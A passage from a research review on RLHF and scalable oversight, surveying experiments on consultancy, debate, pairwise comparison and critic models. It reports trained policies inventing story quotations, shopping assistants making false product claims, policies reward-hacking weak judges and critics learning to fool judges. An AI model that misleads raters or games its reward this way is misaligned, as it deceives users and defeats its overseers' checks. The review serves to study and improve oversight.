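The original authors replied in the LessWrong version. They describe their policy as a "model organism", meaning a model that researchers build with a known flaw to study the consequences. They say they didn't prompt it to deceive people or reward it for doing so, and they consider flawed rewards a normal part of training. They argue that shortened inputs are common too, especially at companies that can't afford to train on long texts. They say they withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, to simulate a rater who has no time to check a long document.

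According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen said the choice followed Khan and colleagues, whose human judges couldn't read the whole story either. The disputed bug therefore came from the consultancy and debate experiments. A reward model that scores an argument about a story it has never seen has the role of a consultancy judge, and the policy has the role of the consultant.

The reward model had fewer safeguards than most of those judges. Chandna and colleagues point out that the earlier judges had access to verified quotations, and some also heard an opponent. Without verification, the policy can invent a passage without penalty, and the trained policy did so.

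A developer who trains a policy to answer questions about a document will normally give the reward model that document too, so withholding the story was a mistake if the set-up was meant to represent ordinary practice. Wen's group presented it as a "standard RLHF pipeline", and most readers would have assumed that the reward model saw the story. Hiding the story is still a reasonable way to imitate a rater who has no source to check or can't follow it, but it doesn't show how often that situation occurs or how large the effect is in a commercial assistant.

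Chandna and colleagues say that, in theory, optimising for human feedback clearly creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has already happened in products trained on users' ratings. They are more doubtful about paid annotators, and they think the reported effects are probably much too large. But they call the underlying risk plausible, particularly for future models.

### When approval favours persuasion

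The two sets of results are compatible if approval training favours persuasion when the rater can't check the answer and the policy can't easily be right. This is an inference, since neither side puts the dispute in these terms, but a small calculation shows why it is reasonable.

Suppose a right answer earns c more reward on average than a wrong one. For a question with two options, let q be the probability that the option the policy thinks likelier is in fact right. The policy's average gain from choosing that option over the other is

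c·q − c·(1 − q) = c(2q − 1)

Suppose also that persuasive writing adds s to the reward of any answer, right or wrong, and let c = 1 and s = 1. A policy that has read the whole story might have q = 0.95, and it gains 0.9 by choosing the likelier answer. With a shortened story and q = 0.55, it gains 0.1. If the policy has the whole story but the rater can barely check the answer, so that c = 0.1, it gains 0.09. Persuasive writing adds 1 to the reward in all three cases. Training strengthens whatever goes with a higher reward, as in the amplification condition that Shapira and colleagues derive, and in the last two cases that is mostly persuasion.

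In the original QuALITY training, both c and 2q − 1 were probably close to zero on most questions. The repair raised both, and accuracy rose.

Even after the repair, if s is above zero, the policy still gains by making its arguments more persuasive, including those for wrong answers. After the repair, 28% of answers were still wrong, and nobody knows how convincing they were. If people would have accepted 70.2% of them, the highest rate in the original study, there would be about 20 convincing errors per hundred questions. The untrained policy, with 51% of its answers wrong and a false positive rate of 46.7%, would produce about 24. Training could therefore have made each error harder to spot while slightly reducing the number people accepted.

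By this reasoning, a rater who can't check answers may be enough to produce convincing errors, even when the policy can find the right answer. When Kenton and colleagues ran single-advocate training in 2026, reward rose while accuracy fell, although the policy at its best had solved about 73% of the mathematics problems.

### Policies that know the answer

A shopping assistant provides a more direct test, because experimenters can control what it knows. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave a model a table of product features that the customer couldn't see. A customer who needed a television with 8K resolution, for example, had to ask the assistant which ones had it. During training, another language model played the customer and rated the conversation when it ended, before learning whether the purchase met the need. As training went on, the ratings rose and the customers' outcomes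 got worse.

In a follow-up, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the same group varied what the table showed about the cheapest product. When the table left out the feature the customer wanted, the rate at which the assistant claimed the product had it rose from 20.9% before training to 84.5% afterwards. When the table showed that the product lacked the feature, the rate of false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

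Liang and colleagues emphasise that the effect was stronger when the assistant didn't know the answer. The difference is statistically significant but not very big. Training multiplied the odds of an unfounded claim by about 21 when the assistant lacked the fact and by about 16 when it knew it. Knowing the truth did little to prevent unfounded claims, because the truth was bad news and the rater couldn't yet find out that the good news was false. In the terms above, c was below zero for these products. The researchers also estimated the assistant's beliefs from its answers to multiple-choice questions, and concluded that it had mostly stopped reporting what it believed rather than become confused about the facts.

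This changes the conditional claim somewhat. A policy that can't find the right answer contributes to convincing errors, but the rater's inability to check answers seems to contribute more. Giving the rater better access to what they need for checking raises the reward for truth. It also lowers the reward for persuasion, because a rater who can check will mark down a persuasive wrong answer.

Liang and colleagues tested this by letting the simulated customer see a simulated outcome of the purchase before rating the conversation. They then had 200 people shop with one of two assistants, the first trained on immediate ratings and the second on ratings given after the outcome. Before buyers learned whether the product met their requirement, they gave the assistants average ratings of 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. Afterwards, the first assistant's average fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71.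 Of the buyers who used the first assistant, 64% regretted their decision, compared with 23% of those who used the second.

The people in this study had no better way of spotting the first assistant's false claims than the simulated customers did, and their first ratings would have rewarded both assistants about equally. Showing the rater the outcome has roughly the same effect for the shopping assistant as showing the reward model the story had for QuALITY. But the human study did not include the model before either kind of training, so it can't show whether approval training made errors harder to spot.

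### Whether access to sources is enough

Raters who have access to the evidence may still use it poorly. Wen's readers had the story, though only for three minutes. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told people that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, then let them research its long answers online. People became more confident in the answers after doing the research, even when the answers were wrong, and this was also true of those who had guidance from GPT-4 on how to check its claims.

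People may not even try to check the AI's answers. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment by Capraro, Marcoccia and Quattrociocchi with questions that AI models usually get wrong, such as the colour of a team's uniform in a film. With AI advice, people's accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, their confidence rose from 30% to 76%, and the share who declined to judge fell from 44% to 3%. Because the researchers chose questions the AI would get wrong, these figures don't show how often assistants mislead people in ordinary use.

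Both experiments show that people accept errors from finished assistants, but not how much of this is due to preference training. The errors might have been just as convincing before that training, since a model can learn fluent, confident prose from its original training text. Separating the effects of the two kinds of training requires showing people the same model's errors from before and after preference training, as Wen's group did, with a reward model that can see the evidence.

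## Whether comparing two responses works like a debate

In most of the experiments so far, people or models judged one answer at a time. Many RLHF raters instead see two responses and pick the better one, which looks a little like judging a debate.

The policy writes the two responses separately, so neither can answer the other. If one exposes a flaw in the other, it does so by accident, and training doesn't reward it for that. Because both usually come from the same policy or similar ones, they often contain the same mistake. A response only has to beat, on average, the other responses the policy tends to write, whereas a debater's statement has to survive whatever reply the opponent gives.

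### What a second response adds

Comparing two responses cancels out a rater's general leniency. In the example from Sudhir and colleagues, the judge accepted both the true answer (at 0.8) and the false one (at 0.6), but would pick the true one if it had to choose between them.

This helps less with training than with measuring accuracy. If a rater adds the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt, e^(r/β) grows by the same factor for all of them and the ideal policy stays the same. Leniency causes errors when different raters score different responses. A generous rater might give a wrong answer 4 out of 5 while a strict one gives a right answer 3, and a reward model trained on those scores would learn to rank the wrong answer higher. Having one person compare both responses avoids this.

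The second response can also show the rater an answer they would not have thought of. A rater reading a confident response about a rare disease may have no reason to doubt the drug it names. If the second response names a different drug, the rater at least knows there is something to check.

### When both responses give the same answer

If a policy is right a fraction p of the time and its responses are independent, the two responses disagree, with one right and the other wrong, in a fraction 2p(1 − p) of pairs.

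| Policy's accuracy | Both right | One right, one wrong | Both wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 70% | 49% | 42% | 9% |
| 90% | 81% | 18% | 1% |

When the policy is 70% accurate, the two responses differ in correctness in 42% of pairs. In the other 58%, both are right or both are wrong, so the rater's choice can only reward something else, which may be worthwhile, such as a clearer explanation, or may just be a confident tone. At 90% accuracy, only 18% of pairs differ in correctness, so fewer comparisons can reward correctness as the policy improves.

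Real responses are not independent, because some questions are easy for a policy and others are too hard. If p varies from question to question with average μ, the share of pairs that differ is

2μ(1 − μ) − 2·Var(p)

which makes 42% an upper limit for a policy that is right 70% of the time. Take a policy that always gets 60% of questions right, always gets 20% wrong, and is right half the time on the remaining 20%. It is still right 70% of the time overall, but only 10% of its pairs contain one right and one wrong response.

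Scoring responses separately has the same problem in a milder form. A rater can give two right answers the same score, which favors neither, but a rater who has to choose between them must pick one. Random choices average out over many comparisons, but if raters consistently prefer the longer or more confident response, the reward model learns that preference.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues tested this in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), using four open models as judges. They wrote responses that followed the same formatting instructions, checked this with a program, and rewrote some to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. They told the judges to consider only the instructions. When the judges scored each response separately, they gave equally good responses identical scores 85% to 93% of the time. When the judges compared the two responses directly, they declared a tie only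 2% to 7% of the time, although the prompt allowed ties.

In a second test, Tripathi and colleagues took pairs of ordinary chatbot responses and changed the style, but not the content, of the one the judge had rejected. This reversed the judge's preference in about 35% of direct comparisons, but in 9% of cases where the judge scored the responses separately. Separate scores are less sensitive to differences of any kind, which may explain part of the gap. But when one response broke an instruction and sounded assertive, judges comparing the pair often chose it, while judges scoring separately mostly still ranked it lower.

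A smaller experiment supports this. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models judge 29 pairs of good responses, 50 times each. When the models scored the responses separately, the average gap within a pair was only 0.19 points out of 10 for one model and 0.36 for the other, yet both still picked winners. On average, 13.6% of the repeated verdicts went against the majority, so most of these choices were not random. One model tended to favour whichever response came first.

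These results are about model judges, so they apply most directly to RLAIF. Some older evidence suggests that the format changes what annotators look at. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings of responses both one at a time and in pairs, and found that the two sets of ratings disagreed on more than half of 500 comparisons. They attribute the disagreement to annotators attending to different qualities in each format.

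### Two consultants side by side

Comparisons look better when the two texts always defend opposite answers. Arnesen and colleagues used this arrangement to find out how much of debate's advantage comes simply from showing the judge both sides. They used 433 of the hidden-story questions and tested three kinds of consultancy:

- In single consultancy, the judge reads one consultant's case for one answer.
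- In ensembled consultancy, the judge assesses a case for each answer on separate occasions, and the researchers average the results. In effect, the more convincing consultant wins.
- In double consultancy, the judge reads both cases together, but neither consultant has seen the other's.

In their debates, both sides wrote an opening speech without seeing the other's and then a second speech after reading it.

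Arnesen and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Before fine-tuning, it sided with the consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant defended the wrong answer in half the sessions. Even if it accepted every correct answer, it must have accepted at least 44% of the wrong ones. They therefore fine-tuned it on human judges' verdicts from earlier debate and consultancy experiments, which made it more accurate and its probabilities more realistic.

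They then trained one version of Llama 3 8B as a consultant and another as a debater. At each turn, the model wrote two versions of a speech for the same side. The judge's eventual confidence in that side, C, served as the score for each version, and a variant of DPO trained the model towards the preference

P(version 0 preferred to version 1) = σ(γ(C₀ − C₁))

where γ is a constant, set to 10 for consultancy and 7 for debate. Ordinary DPO records only which version won. Here, if two consultancy speeches left the judge 80% and 70% confident, the model learned to prefer the first with a probability of 73%. Both versions defended the same answer, so the choice between them could never directly reward correctness. The debater's version had to persuade a judge who was also reading the other side, whereas the consultant's did not.

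The results below are averages over models from different points in training. The "easier" questions are the two-thirds that the debater got right before this training when it could choose which answer to argue for.

| Protocol | All questions | Easier | Harder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
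| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Double consultancy closes seven of the nine points between single consultancy and debate. Four of those come from having a case for each answer, and three from reading the cases together. Debate adds almost nothing further on the easier questions, but it is still 3.7 points ahead on the harder ones. That remaining gap matters for RLHF because a policy's two responses are most likely to both be wrong on the harder questions, which leaves the rater with no correct case to read.

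Debate training made the debaters more persuasive and raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, although the debaters received no reward for making the judge accurate. Training also made the consultants more persuasive, increasing how often the judge sided with them from 36% to about 50% of the time. But the judge's accuracy with consultants showed no clear upward trend, whether it read them one at a time or side by side.

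That last result is weaker evidence about comparisons than it first appears. Arnesen and colleagues trained the consultants only to do well in single consultancy, then tested those same consultants in all three kinds of consultancy. An RLHF policy that learns from comparisons is rewarded for how its response compares with another, so it might learn different habits.

In an experiment that comes closer to testing this, Arnesen and colleagues trained other models for debates with only one speech per side, where neither debater reads the other's speech. For the judge, such a debate is identical to a one-speech double consultancy. The only difference is that the debaters had trained with a rival case in front of the judge and the consultants had not. At the start of training, the judge was equally accurate with both. From halfway through, it was more accurate with every version of the debater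 than with any version of the consultant, and the difference was statistically significant except against the final consultant.

So competition can improve what a model learns even without rebuttal. Rebuttal seems to have contributed little in the longer debates either, since the judge was just as accurate after one speech per side as after two. The speeches from the longer debates and consultancies suggest why a rival helps. The fully trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than it had before this training, while the consultant quoted 70% fewer, a barely significant change. In the consultant's second speech, 98% of the quoted material was repeated from its first. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that unsupported claims look weaker beside a case with better evidence.

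The debaters' methods also worked on a different judge. Across versions of the debater, win rates with the trained judge and with an untrained GPT-4o correlated at 0.98. For consultants, the correlation was 0.51, which suggests they had partly learned the quirks of one judge.

The one-speech result is encouraging for comparisons, but it comes from a small model answering questions about stories, with a program checking its quotations. More importantly, each debater was assigned a different answer from its rival's and knew which answer the rival would defend. An RLHF policy usually writes its responses without being assigned answers to defend.

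### Two solutions from the same policy

Kenton and colleagues tried ordinary comparisons in their 2026 experiment with mathematics problems and a weaker model as the judge. They showed the judge two solutions that the policy had written separately, instead of showing it one and asking whether the final answer was correct. The solution the judge chose earned a reward of 1 and the other earned 0.

The policy hacked the reward faster when the judge compared two solutions than when it saw one at a time. The researchers had expected comparison to make the judge harder to fool, because seeing a correct solution might stop it from believing an incorrect one. They explain that comparisons trained the policy more efficiently towards the judge's preferences, but that the judge "prefers solutions based on factors beyond correctness".

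The arithmetic above suggests where some of those factors came in. At the start the policy solved roughly two-thirds of the problems, so at most 44% of pairs had one right and one wrong solution. The true figure was probably lower, since Kenton and colleagues note that a problem's difficulty largely determines whether the policy's attempts at it succeed. When the judge saw one solution at a time, two correct solutions could both receive full reward. In the comparison, one of them had to receive nothing, so the policy had a reason to keep making correct solutions more appealing. It had the same reason to make wrong solutions more appealing when both in a pair were wrong.

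This is an inference, and the experiment behind it was preliminary. Kenton and colleagues matched the number of judgements in the two versions, but they did not set aside problems for validation or study in detail how the policy was winning. They also did not report how often the judge chose the correct solution when only one of the two was correct.

### Competing for an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) also trains models by having their responses compete without rebuttal. Two small open models wrote sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. Each model wrote two messages for each product, candidate or news story, and 20 simulated people (GPT-4o mini playing different characters) chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the message the majority preferred.

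The audience read only the messages, so it could not check them against the product description or news story. El and Zou used GPT-4o to make that check. With this training method, harmful behaviour became more common in nine of ten combinations of model and behaviour, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. For Qwen, the share of sales pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 0.9% to 1.4%, and the share of social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.0%. The exception was disinformation in Llama's posts, which fell from 7.8% to 6.6%.

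These changes are mostly small in absolute terms, as were the gains in popularity. Qwen's trained sales pitches beat the untrained model's only 50.1% of the time, so Qwen became less accurate about products for almost no benefit. El and Zou did not train a model on separate ratings of each message, so they cannot say whether competition did more harm than approval alone would have. Their results show that a rival message does not keep a model honest when both messages sell the same product and neither side has a reason to correct the other.

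*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) came closer to a contest of arguments, although the arguments never responded to each other. The policy, a small Gemma model, wrote eight arguments about a moral dilemma from a classic novel, all from the same ethical viewpoint, such as utilitarianism. The same model then judged every pair, in both orders, on the quality of the argument. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie.

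The researchers hoped that learning to argue well would also make the model judge well, but the model mainly became more decisive. It used words such as "must" and "should" more often, and of the stylistic features measured, these had the strongest association with reward. On a separate set of difficult dilemmas, the share of verdicts that changed when the options appeared in the opposite order fell from 14.3% to 6.6%.

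The model's judgement did not improve in the same way. Sycophancy in personal advice, measured as how often the model sided with whoever told the story, stayed about the same (45.3% before training and 44.0% after). The model accepted the user's framing of a problem in 7.5% of cases, up from 5.2%. It picked the correct moral of a fable from five options 53.4% of the time, down from 56.5%. Allowing ties was not enough to make competition select for better judgement. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues had no version trained on separate scores either, so their experiment doesn't show how much the tournament itself contributed.

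### Where comparisons reduce reward hacking

Some researchers have found that comparisons make reward hacking less severe. In *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a team at Alibaba trained two creative-writing models, one on scores from an ordinary reward model and the other on comparisons. For the second model, they compared each response with a randomly chosen one of the model's other responses to the same prompt. The response earned 1 if it won and −1 otherwise.

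The model trained on scores learned to pad its work with explanations of how well it had met the request. These explanations averaged 417 units of length per response, compared with 58 for the model trained on comparisons. But the judge that compared responses also wrote principles and a critique before choosing, and the two models were trained with different algorithms, so Jia and colleagues cannot attribute the improvement to the comparison alone.

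Image generation offers a similar result and a possible explanation. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, point out that reward models often give similar images almost identical scores, which a common training algorithm then magnifies. For each image in a group, the algorithm calculates

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

If two images score 0.80 and 0.82, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as for scores of 0.1 and 0.9. The policy therefore learns to optimise tiny differences in score, and its images drift towards oversaturated colours or unnatural darkness. Wang and colleagues replaced each image's score with the share of other images in the group that it beat, and reward hacking fell substantially.

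However, they apply the same formula to these win rates, and two nearly identical images still get −1 and +1 if one of them wins. The benefit must therefore come largely from ranking similar images more accurately, not from avoiding the magnification. They argue that it is easier to say which of two similar images is better than to give each an accurate score.

*ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same case for agents that plan trips or research a topic. As the policy improved, its attempts at a task became more alike, and their scores clustered between about 0.8 and 0.9. Rescoring an attempt could change its score by about as much as the attempts differed from each other. Zhang and colleagues instead ranked the attempts in a knockout tournament, with a judge that also read the agent's reasoning and its use of tools, and the resulting agents outperformed those trained on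 scores. *Elo-Evolve* (2026) also reports better performance from comparisons than from absolute scores, and a further gain from choosing opponents as training progressed.

These results are compatible with the failure in mathematics if comparisons mainly make training more sensitive to what the rater can perceive. In an essay or an image, much of what matters is visible. A rater comparing two essays can see that only one is full of self-praise, and so penalises it. A wrong step in a long proof is harder to see, and a second solution helps only if it does that step differently and the judge notices. If two responses about a rare disease name the same wrong drug, a rater who doesn't know the right one will choose between them on other grounds.

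## What a critique adds to the rater's judgement

A second response helps the rater only if it happens to expose a fault in the first. A developer can instead ask another model, the critic, to look for faults in the policy's answer. The rater then reads both the answer and the critique before assigning the reward. A rater who knows nothing about a rare disease might learn from the critique that the drug in the answer treats a different condition, and could look up that claim to check it.

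The critics in this section get no reward for defeating the policy. Let r(x, y, c) be the reward a rater gives response y to prompt x after reading critique c. The policy's reward is then

independent critic: E_c[r(x, y, c)]

perfect opponent: min_c r(x, y, c)

where E_c averages over the critiques the critic tends to write, and min_c picks the most damaging critique possible. Suppose a rater would give a wrong answer 0.9 and a right answer 0.8, and a critique that exposes the error cuts the wrong answer to 0.1. If the critic finds the error 30% of the time, the wrong answer averages 0.66 and training favours the right one. Finding it more than one time in eight is enough. A perfect opponent would expose the error every time, but it would also use any false objection that the rater believed, so the right answer could lose reward too.

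### Critiques of summaries and code

OpenAI tested whether critiques help people judge before models were good enough to judge much themselves. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model on human-written critiques of summaries, then showed its critiques to people who were looking for faults. These people found about 50% more faults than people working alone. When a summary contained a flaw planted to mislead readers, people found it 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. Just over 70% of the reported faults were judged valid in both conditions, so the extra faults weren't simply false alarms. With critiques, the average rating of the model's own summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

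*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a code critic trained with RLHF on contractors' ratings of critiques. A contractor rating a critique has much the same problem as a consultancy judge, since the objection may sound right and be false. For most of the training data, contractors therefore inserted a bug into the code themselves before rating critiques of that code, so they knew of at least one real fault.

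For naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial complaints more often than people did, though people working with it invented fewer bugs than it did alone. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also included more false ones, and McAleese and colleagues don't know which balance between the two would give the best training data.

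They also tested the critic on ChatGPT training examples that a rater had called "flawless". Where it reported a problem, reviewers who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second person rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. This comparison probably overstates the critic's benefit, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged. A convincing critique could also have persuaded some reviewers that a fault existed when it didn't.

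McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better policy, because it was too expensive to test this by training one policy on assisted ratings and another on unassisted ratings. They note that the assumption could fail if the critic introduces consistent biases.

### Weaker models judging stronger ones

Elasky and colleagues measured how a critique changes the reward on tasks with known answers, using 976 competitive programming problems and the 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. A stronger model both answers and acts as the critic, and a weaker model judges whether the answer is right. They call this proposer-critic debate, although the critic can agree with the answer and its prompt describes the exchange as collaborative. Their baseline is open consultancy.

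Their measure, macro-F1, prevents a judge from scoring well by accepting everything. It is the average of two scores, one for right answers and one for wrong ones:

F1(right) = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

F1(wrong) = 2·TN / (2·TN + FP + FN)

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, TN the number of wrong answers it rejects, FP the number of wrong answers it accepts, and FN the number of right answers it rejects. If 60% of the answers are right, a judge who accepts everything has an F1 of 0.75 on right answers and 0 on wrong ones, for a macro-F1 of 0.375.

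In one pairing, a large Qwen model answered programming problems for a smaller Qwen judge, and about 74% of the answers were right. With consultancy, out of every 100 answers, the judge accepted 16 wrong ones and rejected 3.5 right ones, for a macro-F1 of 0.69. With a critic, it accepted 8.7 wrong ones and rejected 3.4 right ones, for a macro-F1 of 0.83.

The critic raised macro-F1 over consultancy by 14 to 16 points on three of five pairings and had no measurable effect on the other two. The gain on the Qwen pairing fell to 7 points when the judge was given a simpler prompt. In a later update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) added competition mathematics, which brought the total to eight pairings, five of them with gains.

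| Task | Answering model and critic / judge | Answer only | Answer and critique | Consultancy | Critique and rebuttals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.896 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.761 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.846 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.773 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
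| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.752 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.709 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.727 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues mainly compare the last two columns. For RLHF, the "answer only" and "answer and critique" columns matter more, because most raters read an answer without further defence of it. On that comparison, the critique still adds 14 to 18.5 points in the top three rows. On mathematics, though, the gpt-oss judge did about as well with the answer alone as with a critic, and it did better with a critic than under consultancy because consultancy had made it worse.

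Rebuttals added nothing measurable. In the top three rows, judges gave the same verdict with and without them in 94% to 99% of cases. On the programming problems, Elasky and colleagues also added a second consultant that wrote and defended a separate answer. The larger Qwen judge did no better with this addition, and the smaller one did worse. A second consultant did help in the experiment by Arnesen and colleagues, but it always defended the opposite answer to the same question.

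### Fewer wrong answers accepted

On the three original pairings where the critic helped, it reduced acceptances of wrong answers, as a share of all verdicts, by 7.3 to 10 percentage points compared with consultancy, while rejections of right answers stayed roughly flat. The false positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that were accepted, fell from about 61% to 33% for Qwen, 49% to 22% for Gemini and 70% to 47% for Opus.

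Adding a critique to the answer changed the Opus judge's decisions in a different way. With the answer alone, the judge was too strict, accepting about 65% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. With a critique, it accepted 99% and 49%. It accepted slightly more wrong answers, but the gap between the two rates doubled from 25 points to 50.

Elasky and colleagues also used that gap, a_T − a_F (Youden's J), to answer an objection from one of the earlier debate researchers, who suspected that macro-F1 favoured debate simply because consultancy judges agree more often. They replied that the gap was significantly wider with a critic than with consultancy on all five pairings with gains. Accuracy had also risen, by 7.6 to 10.9 points on the original three.

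On this measure, a point of false acceptance counts as much as a point of false rejection. In training, false acceptance can do more damage, because a policy can learn which responses the judge accepts. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects half of all correct programs because of their layout. The policy can change the layout and still write correct programs. Now suppose the judge wrongly accepts 1% of incorrect programs, all of one kind. If the policy discovers that kind, it can write it every time, so a false positive rate that was small before training could become large afterwards. The exception is a problem that the policy almost never solves, because rejecting a rare correct answer may leave the policy with nothing to learn from.

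### A critic who knows more, and a judge who checks

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for a critique to help. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critique instead of taking it on trust.

A critic that is better at checking answers than at producing them doesn't necessarily help the judge. The critic was better at checking in all five original pairings, but it made no difference in two of them. In those two, it classified answers about as well as the judge did with the answer alone, so it had no better information to offer.

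Results with a larger judge support this explanation. On the programming problems, Elasky and colleagues replaced the smaller Qwen judge with a model the same size as the critic. The judge's macro-F1 rose from 0.66 to 0.80 when it saw only the answer, but stayed at 0.85 when it also saw a critique. Critics thus help most when the judge is weak, but a weak judge is also the least able to tell whether the critic is right.

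Claude Opus read a sample of transcripts and recorded whether the judge had checked by doing any work of its own. Where critics helped, judges had checked in at least 91% of the verdicts they got right with a critic present. The gpt-oss judge checked in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic but only 16% to 31% with one. The smallest Qwen judge also checked less when it had a critique.

One programming problem asks for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number s. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, but the answering model's program rejected only totals below n. When the judge had only the program to read, the judge checked it against the examples supplied with the problem and a trivial extra one, then accepted the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out the true minimum. The judge then worked out that the total for three nodes must be at least 5 and saw that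 the program would wrongly attempt a total of 3.

On another problem, the gpt-oss critic correctly warned that a program failed when n = 0. In its table of checks, the judge wrongly wrote that the program had a special rule for n = 0, and it accepted the program with 99% confidence.

However, even the judges that seemed to check may mostly have followed the critic. In the three original pairings with gains, the judges' macro-F1 was within 3 points of the critic's. The larger Qwen judge's recall, the share of cases it labelled correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Critics tend to be wrong on harder questions, which explains some of the drop, but Elasky and colleagues concluded in their update that the judge was probably "just rubber stamping".

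Five pairings are too few to establish either condition. They also can't separate the two, because the critic knew more and the judge checked in the same three pairings, and neither was true in the other two. If judges just copied the critic, the critic's advantage alone would produce the same pattern. Testing whether checking matters would require a critic that is clearly better than a judge who doesn't check. The critic and judge also always came from the same model family or developer, so they may share blind spots.

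A study with people gives better evidence that checking matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to verify sentences written by Gemini, with help from an AI fact-checker. The study concentrated on 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident. It was right on 60.5% of these, while people working alone were right on 71.3%. People relied on the fact-checker too much when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. Showing them only search results and quoted evidence helped when the fact-checker was right and did no harm when it was wrong.

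The fact-checker alone was 87.7% accurate. When people with this evidence decided the uncertain sentences and the fact-checker decided the rest, overall accuracy was 91.3%. But people improved enough with practice that even the evidence stopped helping. These results suggest giving the contractor a passage from a treatment guideline rather than the critic's verdict that the drug is wrong.

### Second opinion or opponent

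An independent second opinion provided nearly all of the benefit in these experiments when the task was to judge a finished answer. The critic had no reward for winning and was free to agree, and one message from it helped as much as a full exchange. The researcher who questioned macro-F1 also objected that this was "a scaffolded grader", not adversarial debate. That description seems fair if the judge mostly adopts the critic's verdict. A developer who trusted the critic enough to accept that could use it as the rater directly.

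But judging finished answers doesn't put any pressure on the model that writes them. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, approximated training by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 answers per question and selecting those that a weaker judge scored highest. The 28 questions covered programming, simpler ARC puzzles and computer-checked proofs. On programming and proofs, stronger selection without a critic raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy. Adding one round of criticism reduced this problem. The critic acted as an opponent because its prompt forbade it to concede, but it hadn't been trained to win.

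Choosing the most damaging critiques, a crude substitute for training the critic, made almost no further difference to accuracy. In a follow-up, averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques helped considerably, while picking the harshest one added little except on programming with rebuttals. So most of the gain again seems to come from having extra opinions. Unlike in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, a rebuttal improved accuracy on programming and puzzles, though it reduced accuracy on proofs. With so few questions, Arcadia Alignment can't rule out a small benefit from a stronger critic.

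An opponent might still find errors that an independent critic misses. In the five original pairings of Elasky and colleagues, critics endorsed between about 22% and 53% of the wrong answers, usually because they accepted the answering model's framing of the problem. Saunders and colleagues found signs that models can detect flaws they don't mention in their critiques. A reward for winning could lead them to mention more of these flaws, but it could also encourage false objections. Critics who were free to agree objected to a right answer in under 2% of puzzles, but in 3% to 11% of programming problems, where a mistaken walkthrough of the code can look convincing to a judge who doesn't run it.

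The policy can also learn to exploit a fixed critic. In the example with rewards of 0.9 and 0.8, the right answer gets the higher average reward only if the critic catches the error in the wrong one more than one time in eight. If the policy learns to write wrong answers whose errors are harder to find, the critic's success rate can fall below that, and a fixed critic gets no further training to raise it.

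## What happens when the critic is trained against the model

A critic can keep up with the policy if the two train together and the critic earns reward whenever the judge rejects the policy's answer. This makes the critic an opponent, as in the debates Irving and colleagues proposed. In the most direct comparison so far, Kenton and colleagues trained models with and without such an opponent in 2026. The policy fooled the judge much less when it had an opponent, but in early runs the critic learned to fool the judge instead.

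### One model in two roles

The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed fixed during training. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The judge could solve about 67% of the held-out problems on its own. The policy started slightly below that level but soon overtook the judge, so a weaker model was judging a stronger one for most of training.

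The version without a critic is RLAIF with a single advocate. The policy reasons in private and then writes a solution. The judge votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct, and the policy's reward r is the share of votes in its favour.

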